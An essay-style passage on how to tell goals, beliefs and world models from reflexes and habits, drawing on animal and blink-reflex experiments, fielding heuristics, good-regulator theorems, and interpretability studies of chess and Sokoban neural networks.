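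| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Changing p alters where the mouse's choice takes it, which corresponds to the belief criterion. Changing q alters how much the mouse gains from being on a given side, which corresponds to the desire criterion. If a mouse switches to the left when either one changes alone, its choice depends on both. Experimenters should change one at a time because, if both change together, a mouse that always turns right by reflex does as well as one that works out which way to turn (last row).

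The mouse also has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that happen before an agent settles on its policy, so that it can take them into account, from changes that happen afterwards without its knowledge. Only the first kind can test whether something is an agent. A boxer's first feint is a change of the second kind.

This definition rules out the utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does. The twitching robot perfectly maximises the amount of twitching, but we can't change the world so that some other movement would produce more twitching. No experiment could therefore show the robot adapting its movements to pursue this supposed goal. In 2011, a commenter on Alexander's essay similarly proposed that a fact is a plausible goal to the extent that the way it depends on the action explains the action. On this proposal, an action can't be its own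 goal, because the connection between an action and itself is too simple to explain anything.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat, which is not an agent by their definition. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reward, since a program that no longer learns can't adapt, but training it again in a changed environment would produce a different one.

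As with the thermostat, only the process that produced a ducking reflex seems to adapt to what ducking achieves. Many people would keep ducking against an opponent who threw only uppercuts, even if warned. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the purpose need not be the individual's own, as with the moth's wing markings.

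The definition and the rat experiments give different results for some learners. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to adapt over many trials and measure its behaviour once learning has settled. A rat that can only repeat whatever was followed by food would count as an agent under their definition, because it would eventually switch levers if the experimenter made a different one produce the food. It would fail Adams and Dickinson's test, because with no food at the lever it couldn't learn that the outcome had become bad. Their test is therefore better for finding out whether an action depends on a current expectation, while the broader definition is better for finding out whether anything, including past learning, fitted the action to its effects.

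### A blink, a pulse and a wooden screen

Experimenters can't easily run these tests with real punches, but they can study a defensive reflex that is easier to measure. A strong electrical pulse at the wrist makes both eyes blink, starting about 45 milliseconds later, through a circuit entirely within the brainstem. *The blink reflex magnitude is continuously adjusted* explains that the blink is larger when the hand is closer to the face. In an experiment reported in *Prepulse inhibition vs cognitive modulation of the hand-blink reflex*, bringing the hand near the face made the blink about 50 per cent larger and about 3 milliseconds earlier.

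The blink also gets larger when the hand is moving towards the face and smaller when moving away. Sambo and Iannetti (2013), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested 15 people and found a boundary, somewhere between 20 and 40 centimetres from the face, inside which the blink was stronger. The boundary was farther from the face in more anxious people. Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018), in *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, later argued that such responses change gradually with distance, and that many apparent boundaries come from testing only a few positions or choosing an arbitrary cut-off.

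So far this could be a reflex whose strength depends on the hand's position. Two further results look more like effects of a belief. *Defensive peripersonal space is modified by a learnt protective posture* (Biggio, Bisio and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Sambo and colleagues put a thin wooden screen between the hand and the face, the blink no longer grew when the hand was near. In the ten people tested, moving the hand close to the face roughly doubled the blink without the screen but increased it by only about 4 per cent with the screen. Hiding the hand from view can't explain the difference, because the blink also grows when the hand is near the face and people have their eyes closed.

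The size of the blink also depended on what people expected. Volunteers held one hand near the face and the other far away. When either hand might get a pulse, having one hand near the face enlarged the blink even if the pulse came to the distant hand. When the experimenters told the volunteers that only the distant hand would get pulses, the position of the other hand did not affect the blink.

The screen is weaker evidence of a belief than it seems. The reflex might respond to a richer cue, such as "something near the face with nothing in between", and a person could learn this from a lifetime of objects that never came through other objects. Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, show how learning from rewards can produce responses that depend on distance from the body. Their simulated learner stores a value Q for each action a in each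 situation s, and after every step it updates the value by the rule

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward the learner just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. α sets how fast it learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. Suppose an object approaches one step at a time, contact gives a reward of −1, the learner can only stay put, and γ is 0.5. Once learning has settled, the value of staying put is −1 when the object is one step away, −0.5 at two steps and −0.25 at three. If the strength of a blink were proportional to the size of these values, it would grow as the object approached, even though the learner would only be looking up values stored from past experience. If it could also detect screens, it would store a value of about zero for an object behind one.

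The effect of the instructions is harder to explain this way. The volunteers had no history of near misses with a hand that an experimenter had declared safe, so they had to understand what they were told. By the standard we applied to the boxer who hears in advance that only the right is a real punch, this is good evidence that a belief affected the reflex. The belief probably had its effect before the pulse arrived. The usual explanation is that the cortex raises or lowers the excitability of the brainstem circuit in advance, and the circuit then responds without further input from the cortex, so a belief can help set the strength of a reflex without helping to trigger it.

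None of this shows that the blink depends on a goal. The volunteers knew that the pulses came through an electrode on the wrist, and that shutting their eyes would do nothing to stop them. If the size of the blink depended on what they expected blinking to achieve, the hand's position would have made no difference. The experiments also didn't test the desire criterion. An experimenter could do so by paying people to keep their eyes open and seeing whether the blink still grew as the hand neared the face. If it did, the person's current wishes would have as little effect on the blink as on the bribed boxer's reflex.

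Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 boxers and 13 people who had never practised a fighting sport. They measured each blink by the electrical activity in the muscles around the eye. In the people who didn't box, this activity averaged 14.95 units with the hand far from the face and 20.64 with it near, an increase of 38 per cent. In the boxers it rose only from 12.86 to 14.65, which was not statistically significant. The increase was also smaller in boxers with more years of practice.

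The boxers' hands were roughly in a guard position, and Biggio and colleagues suggest that a boxer's own raised hand works like the wooden screen. But when the hand was moving towards the face, the boxers' blinks increased as much as everyone else's. If the boxers simply believed that their hands would protect them, we might expect this belief to affect their blinks in both cases. A learned response to one posture seems more likely, although a boxer could reasonably think that a guard isn't safe until it is up. The groups were small, and calmer people may be more likely to take up boxing and stay with it, so training may not explain the whole difference.

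Bufacchi and Iannetti warn against reading too much into changes like these. A response may be larger when an object is near, but a larger response doesn't always mean that the brain represents the object as nearer. They prefer to treat the size of the response as a measure of how relevant an object is to actions that make or avoid contact with the body. A blink that varies in this way is useful to the person, and she can still believe that she is perfectly safe.

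### What the wasp did

The best-known test of this kind in philosophy is an experiment on a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, the source of the label "sphex-ish" for brittle heuristics. The wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, drags it to the edge of her burrow, and leaves it there while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. She seems to keep following a rule after it has stopped serving its goal.

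In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced this account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the inspection forty times and that the others he tested in her colony were just as persistent. But he then tested another colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day he tested wasps somewhere else, and they repeated the inspection every time.

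Two other naturalists, the Peckhams, repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex*, which also eventually dragged its prey straight in. A popular 1931 book described Fabre's persistent wasp and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references, but left out the Peckhams' result when he retold the story in 1963. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made Wooldridge's version famous, and many philosophers, including Millikan, then repeated it as a fact about wasps.

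Keijzer is right that the results don't support the usual moral. But the behaviour of the more flexible wasps doesn't show that the action depends on a goal either. They may have learned that they no longer needed to inspect the burrow, or the urge to inspect it may have faded with repetition, as a startle does. Repeating the visit might even make sense, since something could have got into the burrow in the meantime, and Keijzer mentions that there are sometimes practical reasons for it. Moving the cricket changes only its location, so to find out whether the inspection depends on what it achieves, we would have to change whether the wasp needs to inspect the burrow, in a way she could detect.

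### A habit that looks like a plan

A rule can also pass a test for a goal if its cue includes enough of the situation. Suppose a rat can take a left or a right tunnel. The left tunnel leads to a red room on 80 per cent of trials and to a blue room on the others, and the right tunnel does the opposite. There is always food in one of the two rooms, and it stays in the same room on the next trial 90 per cent of the time. The rat takes the left tunnel, ends up in the blue room, and finds the food there.

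If the rat repeats what worked, it will take the left tunnel again. If it plans, it will work out that the food is probably still in the blue room and switch to the right tunnel, because its chance of finding food is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 through the right and 0.26 through the left. An experimenter who sees the rat switch might therefore conclude that it is planning.

Suppose a third rat has two fixed responses: it goes right if the food was last in the blue room and left if the food was last in the red room. It makes the same choice as the planner on every trial without predicting where either tunnel leads. It could learn these responses by trial and error, since after the food was in the blue room, going right leads to food nearly three times as often as going left. The third rat's behaviour is a habit cued by where the food last was. The experimenter missed this possibility by assuming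 that a habit could depend only on which tunnel last led to food.

We could expose this habit by swapping where the tunnels lead and letting the rats explore the maze with no food in it. The planner would change tunnels on the next trial, while the rat with two responses would need to find food again before it could relearn them. This test is reliable only the first time, because after many swaps a rat could learn four responses, with a cue that includes which way the tunnels currently lead, and would then behave like the planner.

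So no single test can rule out a habit with a sufficiently detailed cue. But each yes-or-no feature of the situation doubles the number of cases such a habit has to cover, so ten features make 1,024 cases. An animal that has practised all of them may just have learned what to do in each. A stored list of responses is much less plausible if the animal acts appropriately in cases it has never practised, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did when they stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill.

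## When does successful behaviour require a model of the world?

Fielders in cricket and baseball can catch a ball without predicting where it will land. They catch balls on flights they have never seen before, so they can't be relying on a stored list of responses. Working out the landing point and running there would require a world model, an internal structure from which an agent can predict what its actions would lead to. Since fielders can succeed without doing this, we can't tell whether an agent has a world model just from how well it handles new cases.

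### Running to catch a ball

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers while a bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each. The speed varied unpredictably, so a ball could land up to about 10 metres in front of the catcher or behind him. In 74 per cent of catches, the catcher was running the right way within 0.84 seconds. At that point, a ball that will land five metres in front of him still looks almost the same as one that will land five metres behind.

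A fielder can choose the right direction by attending to one angle. Let α be the angle of his gaze above the horizontal. Its tangent is the ball's height y divided by its horizontal distance x from him, so tan α = y/x. The table gives the tangent for a fielder who stands still while a ball comes towards him at 15 metres per second and stays in the air for three seconds. (It ignores air resistance and the height of his eyes, and rounds gravity to 10 metres per second squared.)

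| Seconds after launch | Ball will land at his feet | Ball will land 5 m in front | Ball will land 5 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

If the ball is going to reach the fielder, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at a steady rate of one third per second. The growth slows down if the ball will fall short and speeds up if it will go over his head. So he should run forward when the growth slows down and backward when it speeds up.

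A fielder will reach the ball if he can run fast enough to keep the tangent of its angle of elevation growing at a steady rate. This tangent is y/x, where y is the ball's height and x is its horizontal distance from him. If it grows steadily, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down. Since y is then falling to zero, x must fall to zero too, so the fielder and the ball arrive together. Dienes and McLeod (1993), in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, showed that this strategy generally works however much the air slows the ball.

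In Gigerenzer's version of the gaze heuristic, the runner keeps his angle of gaze constant. McLeod and Dienes point out that this can send him the wrong way, since he may have to back away from a rising ball that will land in front of him. The skilled fielders they studied let the angle increase and ran at whatever speed kept its tangent growing at a constant rate.

They were also still running when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a second experiment, McLeod and Dienes raised the launch angle from 45 to 64 degrees, so the ball took about four seconds to come down instead of three. The fielder ran more slowly and arrived at the same moment as the ball, although if he had known where it would land, he could have used the extra second to get there early and wait.

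A fielder who follows this rule doesn't need to represent where the ball will land. The rule gets him there because of how thrown balls fall, much as Cummins's directions get a visitor to his house because of where the streets are. But McLeod and Dienes admit that they didn't directly test what the fielders knew, so a fielder might know where the ball will land without using that knowledge.

Some catches are hard to explain without prediction. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a fly ball, ran to the edge of the field and caught it. In Inside Science, the researcher William Warren replies that this catch is famous because it is so rare, though he calls the general question a "hot debate".

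### When the best plan looks like a rule

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, modelled a catcher who sees the ball imperfectly and has to choose how to run. They looked for the best policy under that uncertainty and found that it can look like a heuristic.

So a steadily growing tangent doesn't show whether a fielder has a world model. An agent that planned with one might run in the same way, but if following the rule is close to optimal, a child could learn it through practice without ever doing the calculation that justifies it. The result also makes the slower run in the second experiment less informative, since a fielder who knew exactly where the ball would land might still run more slowly to save effort.

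Prediction is more useful when the fielder can't keep correcting his run. If he has to take his eyes off the ball, as Mays did, or if the flight is nearly over before he can react, he has to commit to one spot.

The best strategy also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way to pursue a target under different penalties. If the agent isn't penalized for its distance from the target along the way, and later results matter as much as immediate ones, it should head straight for the target's predicted position. Penalizing distance makes it better to chase the target's current position. For example, someone looking after a toddler near a pond should stay close to her the whole time rather than wait where she is likely to end up.

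### Is every good regulator a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to rule out success without a model. Their title was "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcome,

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. H is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally common.

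Suppose a room starts out cold half the time and warm half the time, and it becomes comfortable if a heater is on when it starts cold or off when it starts warm. A regulator that always does this makes the room comfortable every time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Conant and Ashby argue more generally that if a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another from the same starting state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome was more common overall. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome from a given state, and needs only one action for that state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its action is a function of the system's state.

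By this standard, a ducking reflex is a model of the opponent, since the person ducks when a fist is coming and not otherwise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that even a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a model.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that Conant and Ashby assume the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that just copied its input could qualify as a model. We can avoid this by giving the regulator only observations from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator is then equivalent to one that works out the state and acts on the answer. But it might produce the same actions without working out the state, as a fielder may reach a ball without calculating where it will land. Another forum essay, *thoughts on the good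 regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator information in two stages. It has to decide what to remember from the first stage before it learns, in the second, which choice it faces. He assumes that the regulator chooses optimally and remembers no more than it needs, and that the later choices are varied enough for any difference in what it learned to matter in at least one of them. He proves that, under these conditions, the regulator's memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states, given what it has observed.

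For example, suppose a boxer watches her next opponent spar and learns how often his left jab is a real punch. If she will only have to decide whether to duck, she can remember "duck" or "don't duck" and forget the rest. But suppose someone may later offer her a ticket like Rosa's, which pays £10 if the next left jab is real, and she doesn't yet know the price. At £7 she should buy it if the chance is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6. For any two different chances, there is a price at which she should buy the ticket at the higher chance but not at the lower one, so she has to remember the chance itself.

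What she remembers is close to a belief, since she can use it to bet as well as to duck. But to use it as part of a world model, she would also need to know what her actions would do. The conditions are also hard to meet. No animal always chooses optimally, and an animal with spare memory could remember the whole sparring session and work out the chance only when needed.

### Choosing between long goals

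The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could keep looking at the world instead of representing it. A fielder who watches the ball throughout its flight seems to do this. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve only so much without learning how its actions change the world.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), never changes. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities.

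The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is either one sequence of steps or several sequences, of which the agent must complete at least one. Steps include taking an action now, reaching a state next, and reaching a state eventually. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside.

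We can see how the proof works in an environment with two states. A door is either open or closed, and a robot can push it or wait. Pushing an open door always closes it, but pushing a closed door opens it only 30 per cent of the time, because it sticks. Waiting changes nothing. We want to learn the 30 per cent from the robot's choices alone, so we start with the door open and give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

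- wait first, and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes against it when closed; or
- push first, and then have the door open on more than k of those ten pushes.

The robot's first move commits it to one of the two options. A first push doesn't count towards the ten, because the door is open. The chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 0.38, and of at most three, 0.65. A perfect robot therefore pushes first when k is 0, 1 or 2, and waits first when k is 3 or more.

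The robot switches at the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of pushes multiplied by the probability of success. If it switches at k* in a goal with N pushes, Richens and colleagues estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/N. Here the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes the robot would switch at 30, giving an estimate of 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result would give us the whole world model.

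A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is 0.5, it can choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where p is the true probability. A goal with N pushes has a depth of 2N + 1, because each push adds two steps and the first move adds one. The table applies this to the door.

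| Pushes | Failure rate δ | Where the robot could switch | Estimates of the 0.3 | Maximum error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.295 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.275 to 0.315 | 0.06 |

Greater depth can make up for less competence. Even if δ were 0.99, goals with 10,000 pushes would bring the maximum error down to 0.05. But a robot that only faced short goals could still ignore rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a robot that only faced goals with ten pushes could act as if the door never opened.

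Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because the robot could toss a coin to choose its first move and then do its best. It would succeed half the time whatever k is. That is at least half the best possible chance, but its first move would reveal nothing about the door.

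Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved a similar result, that an agent must learn what causes what if it is to adapt to changes in its environment. An agent that only has to achieve new goals in an unchanging environment doesn't need to know which of two things that occur together causes the other.

### Looking one step ahead

Now suppose the robot only pursues goals about what happens immediately after its next action. If the door is closed and the goal is to have it open at the next moment, the robot should push, whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. If we don't already know what waiting does, we can't even conclude that pushing ever works, since both actions might be useless and the robot might have picked one arbitrarily. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any transition probability, the choices of a perfect one-step agent are compatible with every value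 from 0 to 1.

The ducking reflex doesn't meet the conditions of the main theorem either. It produces one response to one kind of cue, and nobody can give it a different goal. A person could have the reflex without any information about where her head will be after she ducks or what she could do next. The reflex may be useful because ducking usually works, but that is no reason to think she has a world model.

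The theorem suggests a way to learn more about the person. We couldn't tell Rosa from Karim because different combinations of p, q and H produce the same ducking. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the goal themselves, which leaves only the probabilities unknown. Suppose we ask Rosa to duck under ten real jabs. She wins a prize if she steps left first and at most k of the jabs miss, or if she steps right first and more than k miss. If ducking avoids nine blows in ten and she chooses well, she will step right when k is below 9 and left when it is 9 or more. From the value of k at which she switches, we would estimate q as 0.85 without having to know how much she minds being hit.

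One such estimate is much less than a world model. But suppose she can also drive an opponent onto the ropes, make him miss, and get back to the centre of the ring, and can choose sensibly between new, similarly long sequences of goals. The more of these goals she achieves, the more information she must have about the effects of her movements. But none of this information need affect the reflex. For example, Alexander's robot kept firing at the hologram even after it had learned how projectors work.

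### A model that the agent never consults

Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent plans with this model, and they draw no conclusion about what the agent knows. Suppose a designer gives the door robot a table that lists its first move for each value of k from 0 to 10. We could recover the estimate of 0.25 from this table, even though the number isn't in the table and the robot never calculates it.

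A robot that consults a world model might choose exactly the same moves. We could tell the two robots apart by oiling the door so that it opened 90 per cent of the time. The best first move would then change for every k from 3 to 8. The robot with a world model could make all six changes by updating one number, while the other would need six new lines in its table. This is like the difference between Evans's two speakers, since a single state in the robot with the model contributes to many of its choices.

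A robot that looks up its responses in a table would have trouble with a wider range of goals. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of goals for their proof, so a fairly short table could meet its conditions. But the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth (doubly exponentially, according to Cifuentes). As with a habit whose cue has many features, the table would soon be too long for an agent with limited memory. This is a good reason to expect a general agent to consult a world model, but it relies on a memory limit that the theorem doesn't assume.

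Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on agents with between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But all these agents had learned explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiments show only that we can recover a model from the choices of an agent that consults one. They leave open whether an agent trained in another way would consult a model.

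Observers can also describe simpler systems as having models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, argue that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as if it had something like a model. This is closer to Dennett's view of the chess program than to a claim that the agent itself uses a model.

A recovered world model also differs from a belief in that it can't be badly wrong. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so their method returns the true probabilities to within the maximum error. A robot that planned carefully with a false model of the door would fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply, although it would have a belief about the door in a fuller sense than the robot with the table. Richens and colleagues show that the method can recover even a false model if the agent's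 choices are assumed to be nearly optimal according to that model, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

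## Can looking inside an agent settle whether it has goals?

The door robot with a table and the door robot with a world model can make exactly the same choices, but anyone who opened them up could tell them apart. Changing one number in the world model would change several of that robot's moves at once, whereas changing one line of the table would change only one move.

We can look for a represented goal in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot is driving to 12 Mill Lane. If it has a represented goal, it should have an internal state that stands for that address and use it to choose its turns. If we changed the state to 40 Park Road, the robot should drive there instead, and should find another way if the usual road was closed. A state like this comes close to meeting Ramsey's demand on representations, because we can predict from what it stands for what will happen when someone changes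 it. A simple ducking reflex has no such state. Changing whatever triggers the reflex could make a person duck more or less readily, but it couldn't make her pursue a different outcome.

This experiment would be hard to run on a boxer's brain, but researchers can read and overwrite any number inside an artificial neural network. These networks pass their input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers the layers produce, called activations, depend on the input. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer does its calculation and usually stay fixed afterwards.

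### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It gives that answer the score

score_k = w_k · g = Σ w_ki × g_i,

where g is the list of activations, and it picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can tell from the delivery robot's activations where the robot is going, the information must be in there somewhere.

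But the robot might not use the information a probe finds. A probe attached to the intelligent module in Alexander's robot could detect the information that shooting the hologram is useless, although the laser fires anyway. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the probe small and by comparing its results with those of the same kind of probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

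To find out whether the network uses the information, they have to intervene. One way is to add the probe's own weights to the activations, so that g becomes g + w_k. The score for answer k is then

w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + w_k · w_k.

The last term is a sum of squares, so the score always goes up, and this alone can make the probe give answer k. We therefore learn something only if the network's behaviour also changes as we would expect from k. Any large disturbance might change the behaviour, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random numbers of a similar size.

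### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but they studied the network alone. Given a position, the network immediately outputs a probability for each legal move. It might compute these probabilities with heuristics, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, or it might take later moves into account.

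In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could check whether the activations for h4 were unusually important.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for one square from the changed board into the run on the original. At the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where White's second move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance of the right move to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the changed square and the one where the first move lands, the most important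 of the other squares would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this connection to zero would have cut a 50 per cent chance to 18 per cent or less. A probe could predict White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

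These results are good evidence that the network uses information about later moves, at least in difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. The effects were larger when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, for example to capture a sacrificed piece, than when it landed elsewhere. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

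### Planning a route for a box

A network could use information about later moves without forming a plan and checking where it leads. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete plan in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

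The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received rewards, and adjusted its weights to make rewarded actions more likely, but its designers gave it no separate part for predicting what its actions would do. After 250 million training steps, it played Sokoban well, and it played better when it had extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influenced what it did.

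The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any did. They trained another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square, so it couldn't work out a route from the rest of the board. The probes still did far better than ones given the raw contents of the square. When the researchers drew the predictions for the whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

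The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent first formed an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of what it would do became more accurate. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest, because it consists mostly of examples like the blocked route.

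For the intervention, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without the intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

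| Layer they changed | Agent walks the long way: probe's weights | Agent walks the long way: random numbers | Box goes the long way: probe's weights | Box goes the long way: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers sometimes worked too, and their success rate varied a lot from one set to the next. But the probe's weights did consistently better, and the altered agent carried out a different plan that still got the boxes onto the targets.

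*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar Sokoban network in more detail. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels (a channel is one activation, repeated for every square) hold the planned routes. When these channels were stopped from carrying information from one step to the next, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Disrupting 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not only due to the number of channels.

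The weights between the route channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, and another route can then develop. So this agent uses at least part of a world model, although the theorem on general agents doesn't establish whether an agent uses the model its choices encode. The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to improve the agent. It had only trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 board after they multiplied the weights that extend its routes by 1.4.

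By our definition, this agent has a represented goal, because its plan represents outcomes, such as this box reaching that target, and it uses the plan to choose its moves. The more general goal of getting every box onto a target may not have a state of its own. It may exist only in the way the network builds routes backward from targets, as an instruction that the network executes without representing it, like those in Cummins's chess programs. The intervention doesn't test this, because it changes the route but not the destination. Researchers could overwrite the activations that mark the targets, but if the agent then pushed boxes onto bare floor, the natural explanation would be that it was mistaken about where the targets were.

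### Arithmetic without a method, and chess answers that go unused

Other networks get the right answers without any general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. For 68 + 27, one rule might favour answers that end in 5 when the two numbers end in 8 and 7, and another might favour answers in the nineties when one number is in the high sixties and the other in the high twenties. Only 95 satisfies both, although neither rule adds the numbers. But researchers have also found networks that learned a proper algorithm for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. We can't tell from correct sums alone which kind of network produced them.

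Sandmann and colleagues found an intermediate case in the same chess network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They worked out which move the network would make if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got similar results to those for solved puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects, so the network had apparently found the right move but not played it.

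In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, the right move began a line that included a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think its last layers have learned a general tendency to play safe, which is sensible in most games but overrides the right answer in these puzzles. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice. The network then found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

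The shift may work partly by simply making the network more aggressive, which would often help because so many of the answers are sacrifices. On a more general set of puzzles, the shift recovered 62.4 per cent of the lost answers, but it also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The difference suggests that the network was suppressing some answers, but recovering them can't account for all of the improvement.

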